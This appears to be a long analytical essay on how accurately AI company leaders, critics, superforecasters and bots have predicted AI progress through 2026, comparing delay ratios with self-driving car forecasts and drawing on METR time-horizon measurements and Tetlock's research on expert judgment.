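A contest with new human forecasts supports the claim that bots nearly match human forecasters. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the bots did worse, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% range of −4.87 to 2.37. They had scored −20.03 in the previous contest, in the second quarter of 2025. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's contests as evidence that people were still ahead "by a large margin",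 which is no longer true of the teams. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

These results may not hold for other kinds of questions. ForecastBench is only two years old, and the Metaculus questions resolved within months, so neither tests forecasts of where AI will be in five or ten years. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with checks on data centres. They answered 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, rejected these estimates, arguing that the question was unlike those the systems had done well on and that AI specialists had beaten superforecasters on AI before. He conceded that he was rejecting the systems' advice the first time it seriously challenged his views.

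## Have the heads of AI companies and their critics been right about AI?

The heads of AI companies have mostly expected AI to do things sooner than it did, though their dates have been more accurate than the ones carmakers gave for driverless cars. Their best-known critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, predicted 2025 more accurately than they did. But he also dismissed a forecast about mathematics as fantasy, and it came true about two months late.

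### Fourteen forecasts that have come due

The table contains fourteen forecasts made in 2023 or later by Marcus, companies that build AI, or people who run or used to run such companies. Each forecast is about what AI would do, excluding cars and jobs, and has a deadline. By 5 December 2026, either the deadline had passed or the prediction had come true. Hits and misses both qualified, but all fourteen forecasts are fairly well known, so they are not a random sample of what these people and companies predicted.

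Words in quotation marks are the speaker's own, and the rest is paraphrase. Dario Amodei's words come from *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a transcript of a Council on Foreign Relations event. Elon Musk's come from *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). Eric Schmidt's words and the wording of OpenAI's forecasts about discoveries come from Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that collects and grades forecasts. The delay ratios follow the same rule as those for self-driving cars.

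| Speaker | Date | Forecast | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Apr 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | Not by the end of 2025 | At least 1.5 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Jan 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Clear at Anthropic by autumn 2026 | At most 1.8 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Jan 2025 | A drug designed with AI in clinical trials by the end of 2025 | In October 2026, first human trial still planned | At least 1.8 |
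| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mar 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | Over 90% at Anthropic in Sept 2026 | At most 3.1 for Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | Mar 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months | Over 90% at Anthropic in Sept 2026 | Probably at least 1.5 |
| Dario Amodei | Mar 2025 | Models that could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon: "We may actually hit that this year" | Anthropic adopted its safeguards for such models in May 2025 | 0.2 |
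| Eric Schmidt, formerly Google | Jul 2025 | "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based" | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in Sept 2026 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | Oct 2025 | An automated research intern by September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's account | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | Nov 2025 | In 2026, AI "capable of making very small discoveries" | Large discoveries by Sept 2026 | At most 0.8 |
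| OpenAI | Nov 2025 | "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond | Sept 2026 | 0.3 |
| Gary Marcus | Jan 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Right | None |
| Gary Marcus | Jan 2025 | Agents heavily hyped in 2025 but unreliable outside narrow uses | Mostly right | None |
| Gary Marcus | Jan 2025 | No system solves more than four of ten set tasks by the end of 2025 | Right | None |
| Gary Marcus | On Schmidt's forecast | "pure fantasy" | Wrong | None |

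Of the ten events that companies and their leaders forecast, six came late, one came on time and three came early. The median ratio is about 1.4, compared with about 2 for the famous promises about cars. Two of the three early events were discoveries that OpenAI had forecast in writing, so companies can underestimate their own products.

Hassabis missed a forecast about Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs. Reuters reported in January 2025 that he expected a trial within the year. By October 2026 Isomorphic was planning its first human trial for the end of 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Trials require safety studies and regulators' permission, so this delay is weaker evidence about the software than a missed coding forecast would be.

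Amodei's forecast about biological weapons also needs a caveat. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a new model was dangerous enough to need them, but it had not shown that the model could enable a novice to make such a weapon.

### Whose code did Amodei mean?

In an answer about jobs, Amodei said that "we are not far from the world" in which AI writes 90% of the code, and described what "the programmer" would still have to do. This sounds like a forecast about programming everywhere, but he introduced it with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own engineers.

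If he meant everyone, he was wrong. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) cites later estimates of around 25–30% at major companies. Unless the whole industry has since passed 90%, the ratio is already at least 3.4.

If Amodei meant code at Anthropic, his forecast came true at most a year late. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed there in September 2026, according to Ducellier (2026), *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, which took the figure from the company's filing for its planned share sale. Amodei had said in October 2025 that the forecast was already true inside Anthropic, which would make the ratio about 1.2. The filing is better evidence than his statement because a false number in it can bring a lawsuit. However, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the company and existing shareholders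 both plan to sell shares, which gives them a reason to impress investors.

Taylor marks the forecast false "in the relevant sense" and objects that the number of lines is the wrong measure. Anthropic's own figures support the objection. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). If engineers still wrote as much by hand as they had in 2024, Claude's share would be 44/45, or about 98%. The share could therefore have passed 90% largely because the company produced far more code, without people writing any less.

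Writing code is also only part of building AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Amodei allowed for something like this in his original answer. He expected human programmers to become more productive while AI still did small parts of the job badly, and to lose those parts only later. The first half of that forecast has been roughly right.

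### Agents, an intern and a mathematician

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Altman's forecast about agents as missed. That is fair for most companies in 2025. But Altman had written only that the first agents might arrive, and programmers were giving them real work by the end of that year. Marcus's prediction that agents would be unreliable is consistent with this, because an agent that makes mistakes can still be useful to a programmer who checks its work. Altman's forecast seems most accurate for AI companies, which have unusually skilled staff and more interest than most in using their own products.

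OpenAI set the goal of a research intern and, in *Research acceleration* (2026), judged for itself that it had met the goal. A later OpenAI article, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. An intern who finished fewer than half of such tasks without help could still be useful. Because OpenAI chose a word as loose as "intern", its ratio of 1.0 is weaker evidence than Schmidt's 1.2.

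Schmidt's forecast was bold when he made it. Months earlier, AI researchers had estimated in a survey that the solution of a famous open problem was about thirty years away. He didn't name a particular problem, so AI arguably became a world-class mathematician a little before or after September 2026, but he was close either way. He also expected world-class AI programmers within one or two years, a period that ends in July 2027.

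One enthusiast, Aidan McLau, was even bolder than Schmidt. In 2024 he put a 60% chance on one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. He was about nine months too early, and his squared error is 0.36. Todd, who wrote the October 2026 review of AI forecasts, had given such a solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, for a squared error of 0.86. Although Todd was more cautious, McLau scored much better because McLau's question had a shorter deadline and he was not very sure of the answer.

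### How the critics did

Marcus was right on all three of his predictions for 2025 in the table. He also offered to bet Musk a million dollars that AI would not outsmart every human by the end of that year, but Musk did not reply. Marcus was predicting that things would not happen within a single year, so someone who always expected little change would have made the same predictions. He still deserves credit, because several well-informed people predicted the opposite.

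Marcus's ten tasks come from a bet, running to the end of 2027, with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They range from things ordinary people can do, such as following the plot of a film, to writing books worthy of a Pulitzer prize. Taylor thought AI could perhaps do one of them, on reading comprehension, by the end of 2025. In September 2026, Marcus himself put the number solved at "approximately zero".

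Marcus's worst error was calling Schmidt's forecast of AI mathematicians "pure fantasy", which implies much more than a two-month delay. He could still claim that the deadline passed without them, since nobody has shown that they existed by July 2026.

Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, made broader claims about language models. In a 2022 interview, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explained this. GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023. A forecast of "never" can't have a normal delay ratio, because any arrival makes it wrong.

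In 2023 LeCun offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. Let e be the chance that any given token takes the answer off course. If the errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens only 0.005% of the time. The algebra is right, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, which proved wrong. Later models learned to notice mistakes and start again, and programs such as proof checkers can identify their errors. Without this ability to recover, models could not have produced long mathematical proofs.

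LeCun's prediction that language models would fail at long tasks has not held up, since the systems that now do these tasks are still language models writing one token after another. He could reply that training by trial and error and checking by outside programs are additions to the plain language models he was criticising. This is partly true, and it supports his view that such models needed something more. It is too early to judge his view that human-level AI is about a decade away.

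*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a better format for sceptical forecasts. It follows up ten predictions of things that AI would not do by the end of the year. The least confident, at 80%, was that AI would not play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old. Two Claude models finished Pokémon games in May and June, the faster in about 50 hours, so that prediction appears to have failed with half the year left. A critic who names the task and the probability in advance can be shown to be wrong, whereas LeCun's "never" and Marcus's "fantasy" can only lead to arguments about what they meant.

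### Is "six months" really six to eighteen?

In his review of the 18 months to October 2026, Todd ranked AI experts ahead of superforecasters and the public, though all three underestimated the pace of progress. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, "and only a little". His rule of thumb is that what a leader expects in six months will happen in six to 18, a delay ratio of between 1 and 3.

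The table gives the rule some support. None of the ten forecasts by companies and their leaders has a ratio clearly above 3. Six have ratios of about 1 to 2 so far, and three came true early. The other, Amodei's 90% forecast, has a ratio of about 3 or below if he meant Anthropic, but clearly above 3 if he meant the whole industry.

But an 18-month review can hardly produce any other answer. A six-month forecast that came true within the review period took at most 18 months, so its ratio could not exceed 3. The review also misses promises that still haven't come true, which are likely to have the worst ratios. The comparison had to leave out forecasts for 2028 or later, which include most of the leaders' claims about general AI.

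Optimistic forecasts also did unusually well in this period. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, but it did. The same leaders' forecasts would look less accurate over a period of slower progress. In 2020 Musk expected AI to be "vastly smarter" than people within five years, one of six missed forecasts of his that Keenable lists. Amodei's assessment of his own forecasts is less exact than Todd's. Looking back over three years in a 2026 interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". If a forecast for two years ahead comes true two years late, its delay ratio is 2.

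Todd also has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of repeating chief executives' hype. Finding that the executives were nearly right helps him answer that accusation. But he does report his own errors, including the 7% forecast and several benchmark forecasts that were too low.

Nardo's choice of subjects matters more than his motives. Most of the forecasts he reviews are about test scores, mathematics and company revenue, where progress was fast. But he argues that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops. Leaders whose forecasts of a model's abilities are only slightly early may still expect its effects much too soon.

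So Todd's order is probably right for AI capability in 2025 and 2026. The six-to-18 rule is less well supported, because it describes only a handful of short-term forecasts made while progress was speeding up. Applied to longer forecasts, it gives ranges too wide to be very informative. Hassabis's latest forecast of two to three years, for example, would become anything from two to nine years.

### Why public ledgers make leaders look worse

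Websites that grade famous AI forecasts report worse results than Todd does. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its eleven forecasts and counted only one as correct. Taylor graded twelve forecasts about 2025 and found ten false or mostly false, nine of them because the forecaster expected too much of AI. The only fully correct forecast was Marcus's. Keenable lists 44 missed predictions by 30 people, and only two of those predictions were too pessimistic.

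Keenable collects only misses, so its list can't show how often anyone was right. It also requires that the deadline has passed, which hides pessimistic errors. A forecast that AI will do something by 2025 is easy to mark wrong in 2026, but a forecast that AI won't do it before 2050 can be just as wrong without appearing on such a list. The surveyed researchers' forecast that AI would need until about 2054 to solve a famous mathematics problem was one of the worst in the field. Its deadline is 28 years away, so it would not qualify even if Keenable accepted surveys.

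A related problem Taylor mentions is that people who make notable forecasts about the near future tend to expect large changes. Her sample includes posts by little-known enthusiasts, whose wrong forecasts are not evidence about chief executives. One of them expected half of all white-collar jobs to disappear within six months.

Forecasters can also get too much credit in these ledgers. The only prediction AI Forecast Ledger counts as correct is the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at only a little over 16%. Paul Christiano, the researcher on the other side of the bet, said 8%, so Yudkowsky was closer, but he did not predict that it would happen. The AI Prophecy Index, which grades with AI assistance, assessed a predicted doubling every six months partly by looking at spending by large technology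 companies. That spending was doubling about every 14 months, which the index called "slightly slower than predicted".

### The main forecasts still open

Several of the boldest forecasts fall due within weeks.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2025 | Digital superintelligence, "next year for sure" if not in 2025 | End of 2026 |
| OpenAI executives | Sept 2026 | An AGI system inside the company | End of 2026 |
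| Anthropic | 2025 | AI that matches Nobel prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Dario Amodei | Jan 2026 | AI does most of a software engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 |
| Elon Musk | Aug 2026 | AI does "anything digital" at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2025 | 50% chance of AGI | 2028 |
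| Demis Hassabis | Oct 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Sam Altman | 2025 | AGI "during this president's term" | January 2029 |
| Dario Amodei | Mar 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel prize winners that can do any remote work, with 70–80% confidence | March 2027 to March 2029 |

Amodei made his January 2026 forecast in a discussion at Davos that Versolexis (2026) transcribed. He also stood by his earlier prediction that AI would reach the level of a Nobel prize winner in 2026 or 2027, and said those dates would not turn out to be "that far off".

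Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that he was "updating nearer and nearer", but his predicted dates for AGI have changed much less than the headlines suggest. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, notes that outlets disagree about Hassabis's earlier dates. In 2025 he said AGI was three to five years away, or roughly 2028 to 2030. According to 澎湃新闻, he gave the same range in June 2026, which moved the window a year later. His October answer moved it back to about where it had been in 2025.

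Hassabis also has an unusually clear test for AGI, which is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. If he holds to it, others will be able to tell whether he was right.

OpenAI's statements about AGI show why these forecasts need such a test. On 3 September 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, introduced a new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives considered themselves 80% of the way to AGI. If Brockman's launch counted as the arrival of AGI, Legg and Altman would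 both have been too cautious, and Musk's forecast of April 2024 would have been only about eight months late.

Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that two researchers disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. If they can agree on the outcome, a "yes" would favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1, and a "no" would favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he also makes predictions for 2027 that will be easy to check. He expects AI to beat any game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

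## Why did self-driving cars come later than forecast and AI test scores sooner?

A language model can set a record on a hard test by solving half of the problems, but driverless cars had to become extremely reliable before people could use them. Confirming each improvement in the cars took a great deal of driving, while AI companies could raise test scores by buying more computing power and running cheap trials. These differences help explain why executives and forecasting crowds expected driverless taxis too soon, while AI researchers and superforecasters expected many of AI's test results too late.

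### What each factor of ten in reliability costs

American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. Let F be the chance of a failure in any one mile. A car with that failure rate has a (1 − F)ⁿ chance of driving n miles without a failure. If a fleet drives so far without one that this chance is down to 5%, its owner can be 95% confident that the true rate is below F. The distance is

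n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

For deaths, this comes to 275 million miles. The table applies the formula to a range of failure rates and to Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet of 100 cars, which drive day and night at 25 miles an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 12 hours |
| One in 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 5 days |
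| One in 1 million miles | 3 million | 50 days |
| One in 10 million miles | 30 million | 16 months |
| One in 100 million miles | 300 million | 14 years |

A fleet that fails even once has to drive further. Researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate similar to human drivers' to within 20%.

Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. By the formula, that record could rule out only death rates above about one per 430,000 miles, which is more than 200 times the human rate. Executives who named dates in 2016 therefore had almost no road evidence about the rarest and worst accidents.

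However, a company doesn't have to prove its death rate before it starts. Injuries and minor crashes are common enough that a few million miles can provide useful data about them, and Waymo opened its Phoenix service long before it had driven 275 million miles. The need for so many miles explains slow, cautious expansion better than it explains the date of the first ride.

Engineers had to make the cars more reliable as well as prove that they were. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that the distance Teslas drove before their owners had to take over was doubling about every 20 months. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, relied on data from owners, who might use the software only where they trust it. It had no usable figures for Waymo, which was probably far ahead.

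Successful demonstrations can hide how much work is left. A car that fails once every 100 miles will complete a ten-mile demonstration about nine times in ten, but an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have 120 failures.

### Permits, liability and one city at a time

When a carmaker tells owners to supervise the car, the driver carries much of the blame for a crash. A company that removes the driver takes on that risk, so it has a reason to wait even when the software is good. It also needs permission, as Waymo did for its Bay Area expansion.

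Growth costs more for a taxi company than for a software company, because more rides require more cars and each new city requires depots, chargers and staff. Mistakes can also halt a whole service, as happened to Baidu in Wuhan.

Brooks blames the executives' background in software for their forecasting dates that were too early. They were used to releasing programs, not physical objects, and assumed driverless cars would replace human drivers on unchanged roads. Earlier changes in transport came with new infrastructure, such as canals, railways and airports, and Brooks thinks driverless cars could have arrived much sooner if governments had put equipment on the roads to help them. That is doubtful, because roads take a long time to rebuild and, by his own account, driverless trains are still not widespread even though they have had tracks to themselves.

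### Why test scores rose so quickly

METR's time horizon is the clearest measure of how fast AI has improved at software work. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the length of task, timed on skilled people, that an AI system completes half of the time. METR fits a curve to each system's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

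Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average β is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

A system's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. With β at 0.6, a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a horizon of about three hours at 80%. If the curve held that far, the horizon at 99% would be five minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because it would need many more tasks to measure one accurately. But the curve shows how a system can break test records years before anybody could trust it with a job like driving.

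Trials also take much less time on a benchmark than on a road. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a full test involves about 1,000 runs and takes a week or two in practice, though it would take about a day if nothing broke. The imaginary fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive its 275 million miles.

AI companies can train models on trials that cost little to run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. This works best when software can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. It also describes a test without a checkable answer, in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them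 useful.

More computing power has generally improved benchmark scores along an S-shaped curve, so companies that could raise money could buy progress fairly predictably. The choice of benchmarks may exaggerate how fast AI has improved. METR suggests that benchmark writers may favour subjects in which AI is about to improve.

### Reading growth on the wrong scale

On 20 April 2026, when LEAP began asking its panel about the end of the year, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. If the horizon doubles every d days, it will reach 1.5 × 2^(255/d) hours by the end of the year, 255 days later. The published doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). They are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%.

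| Assumption | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line: the gain of the previous 255 days repeats (taking past doubling as every four months) | 2.6 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days, METR's rate since 2019 | 3.7 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days, its rate since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days, its rate since 2024 | 10.9 hours |

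A straight line gives the lowest forecast, because it adds the same number of hours in each period when the number is multiplying. LEAP's medians of about 3.5 hours were higher, and close to what the seven-month rate gives. So the typical panellist probably erred by using an old growth rate, or by lowering a newer one out of caution. METR had published the faster rates in January, three months before the survey.

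Even forecasters who knew the measure well guessed too low. In January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

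METR published new measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If that means 50% success on 40-hour tasks, the curve above gives 80% success on tasks of about eight hours, more than twice the LEAP medians. This conversion is rough because METR has changed its tasks.

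METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

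According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so a model that improves slightly can cross that range quickly. A time horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could account for some of the apparent speed-up since 2023, because GPT-4 started at under four minutes. It can't account for all of it, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 already had a one-hour horizon in early 2025, and even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6, a year later, implies a doubling about every five months.

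Percentage scores cause a similar mistake. Many researchers model a benchmark score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a system's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D))), so C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% (a step of 0.71) is almost as large as a rise from 10% to 20% (0.81), though it looks trivial on a chart of percentages. After a rise from 2% to 4%, four more equal steps in capability would give scores of 8%, 15%, 26% and 42%, while a straight line through the percentages would give 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in late 2024 and 94% by September 2026.

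Percentages near 100% make the remaining work look smaller than it is. In log-odds, improving from 99% to 99.9% is a step of 2.3, as large as the step from 24% to 76%. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) suggests that progress on an autopilot may be "a long march through the nines", with everything below the last fraction of a percent equally useless. A chart of percentages could therefore have made driverless cars look nearly finished while making AI mathematics look hopeless.

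Lewis also warns against treating these steps as real units of ability. Other S-shaped curves fit the scores about as well but give different step sizes, so whether going from 2% to 4% is as large an improvement as going from 10% to 20% depends partly on which curve a researcher picks. This undermines claims about exactly how fast AI is improving, but a straight line still fails because it eventually predicts scores above 100%.

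### Does capability come early and deployment late?

It is often said that AI capabilities arrive sooner than people expect and that their use in the world arrives later. Competition mathematics and driverless taxis fit this pattern well, but two other cases depart from it in opposite directions.

| Development | Type | Forecasts were | A likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition and research mathematics | Capability | Too late | Software and experts can check answers |
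| Folding laundry | Capability | Too early | Robots need slow physical trials |
| Driverless taxis in many cities | Deployment | Too early | Errors are dangerous, and each city needs a fleet |
| Revenue of AI companies | Deployment | Mostly too late | Customers subscribe online and can check the output |

AI companies found paying customers before their products were reliable. A programmer can discard a bad answer and ask again, but a self-driving taxi company can't undo a collision. AI companies can also sell subscriptions in a new city without opening a depot there, as a taxi company would have to. Their revenue shows that people pay for AI, but not that AI has changed the wider economy.

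A capability can be late too, as with laundry folding, which AI researchers had expected by 2022. Slow fields may catch up. In 2025 METR found that AI's horizons for operating a computer by screen and mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, but were growing about as fast. METR had few examples of fields with such short horizons, though, so it could not say whether horizons in others would grow as fast.

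The gap between tests and use exists even inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI models can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of the gap may come from staff giving the models impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses, and some from his method of converting benchmark scores into hours. He estimates 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. With the rough estimate of eight hours instead, the ratio would still be 40.

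METR attributes this to its tasks being cleaner than most work. They come with full instructions and a program that checks the result, while an employee has to deal with colleagues, unwritten requirements and old code. A forecaster will therefore learn more by asking how easy it is to run a trial, whether software can check the result and how much harm an error does than by asking whether a question concerns capability or deployment.

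### Can skill at forecasting AI carry over to politics?

Nardo argues that people with good records on AI earned them on unusually convenient questions. They beat others largely "by taking log-linear graphs seriously", meaning graphs that show steady percentage growth as a straight line. Nobody can extend a line to answer the questions that now matter, which include how the public will respond to an AI disaster, whether the United States and China will negotiate, and whether a crisis over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips.

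Nardo's other evidence is that the forecasts are becoming vaguer. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* alone over a weekend and described a single future five years ahead. *AI 2027* looked only two years ahead and drew on a team and months of modelling, yet it gives wide ranges of dates and two endings. Nardo thinks this is because politics and other hard-to-predict subjects now matter more.

That part of the argument is weak. People who give wide ranges may simply be more honest, and a single detailed story can look precise even when its writer is unsure of it. The record of correct forecasts about technology and wrong ones about politics is better evidence, although much of it comes from the same few people.

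Some economic questions are predictable. *AI 2027* came close on OpenAI's revenue for 2025, which had a short but usable trend. Job losses are harder to forecast because nobody has a count of jobs lost to AI that a forecaster could extend. Predictability depends more on whether a question has a steady series of past measurements than on whether it is about the economy, and most political questions have no such series.

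Politics could also make capability itself harder to forecast. The doubling time METR has measured since 2019 comes from years when companies could keep buying more chips and releasing stronger models. No one could have used METR's data to predict the American government's restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

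## Which incentives and habits go with accurate forecasts?

Forecasters differ in accuracy even when they answer the same questions, so the kind of question can't be the only cause. In randomised experiments on geopolitical questions, a 45-minute training course and working in a team both made people more accurate. The best forecasters in these experiments also revised their estimates often. Nobody has run a similar experiment on the rewards that executives or academics face. Incentives probably help explain why executives predict early dates, but they don't explain the record on AI well.

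### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics, which he scored in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts, according to the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap. Collins explains in notes on the book that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government gaining, keeping or losing strength at the next election. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. Their predictions were more accurate than those of a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but barely more accurate than giving every outcome a one-third chance.

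Experts were much less accurate than statistical models, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, although they matched or beat some simpler rules. They did about as well as educated people forecasting outside their own field. Both groups overestimated the chance of change, but the experts overestimated it more. Carmakers also overestimated the chance of change with driverless cars, while superforecasters underestimated it with AI.

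How forecasters thought mattered more than their credentials. Using labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who combine many small ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. When a forecast failed, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. When a forecast succeeded, hedgehogs moved by 80% of the required amount, about four times as much as after a failure.

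Experts whose forecasts were wrong often said they had been nearly right, or right except for the timing. Geoffrey Hinton later used the timing defence for his forecast about radiologists. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for such near misses, but the hedgehogs caught up only when the credit was implausibly generous.

The evidence linking fame to poor forecasting is weaker than people often assume. Tetlock (2006), in *Expert political judgment*, reports that balanced thinkers were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28), so thinking style accounts for about 8% of the variation in prominence. Tetlock believes the causes run both ways, since journalists like confident experts and confident experts like attention. Some hedgehogs said they were trying to impress reporters rather than be accurate, but LeCompte notes that this motive seemed unrelated to their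 accuracy. That counts against the idea that experts forecast badly because they want publicity, although people may not describe their own motives honestly.

### What the Good Judgment Project tested

From 2011, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and his colleagues entered as the Good Judgment Project and won, and the term "superforecaster" comes from their work. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence.

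The table gives Brier scores from the second year, grouped by how far into a question's open period people made the forecast. The project used a scale from 0 to 2, so the scores here are half the published figures, which puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
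| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
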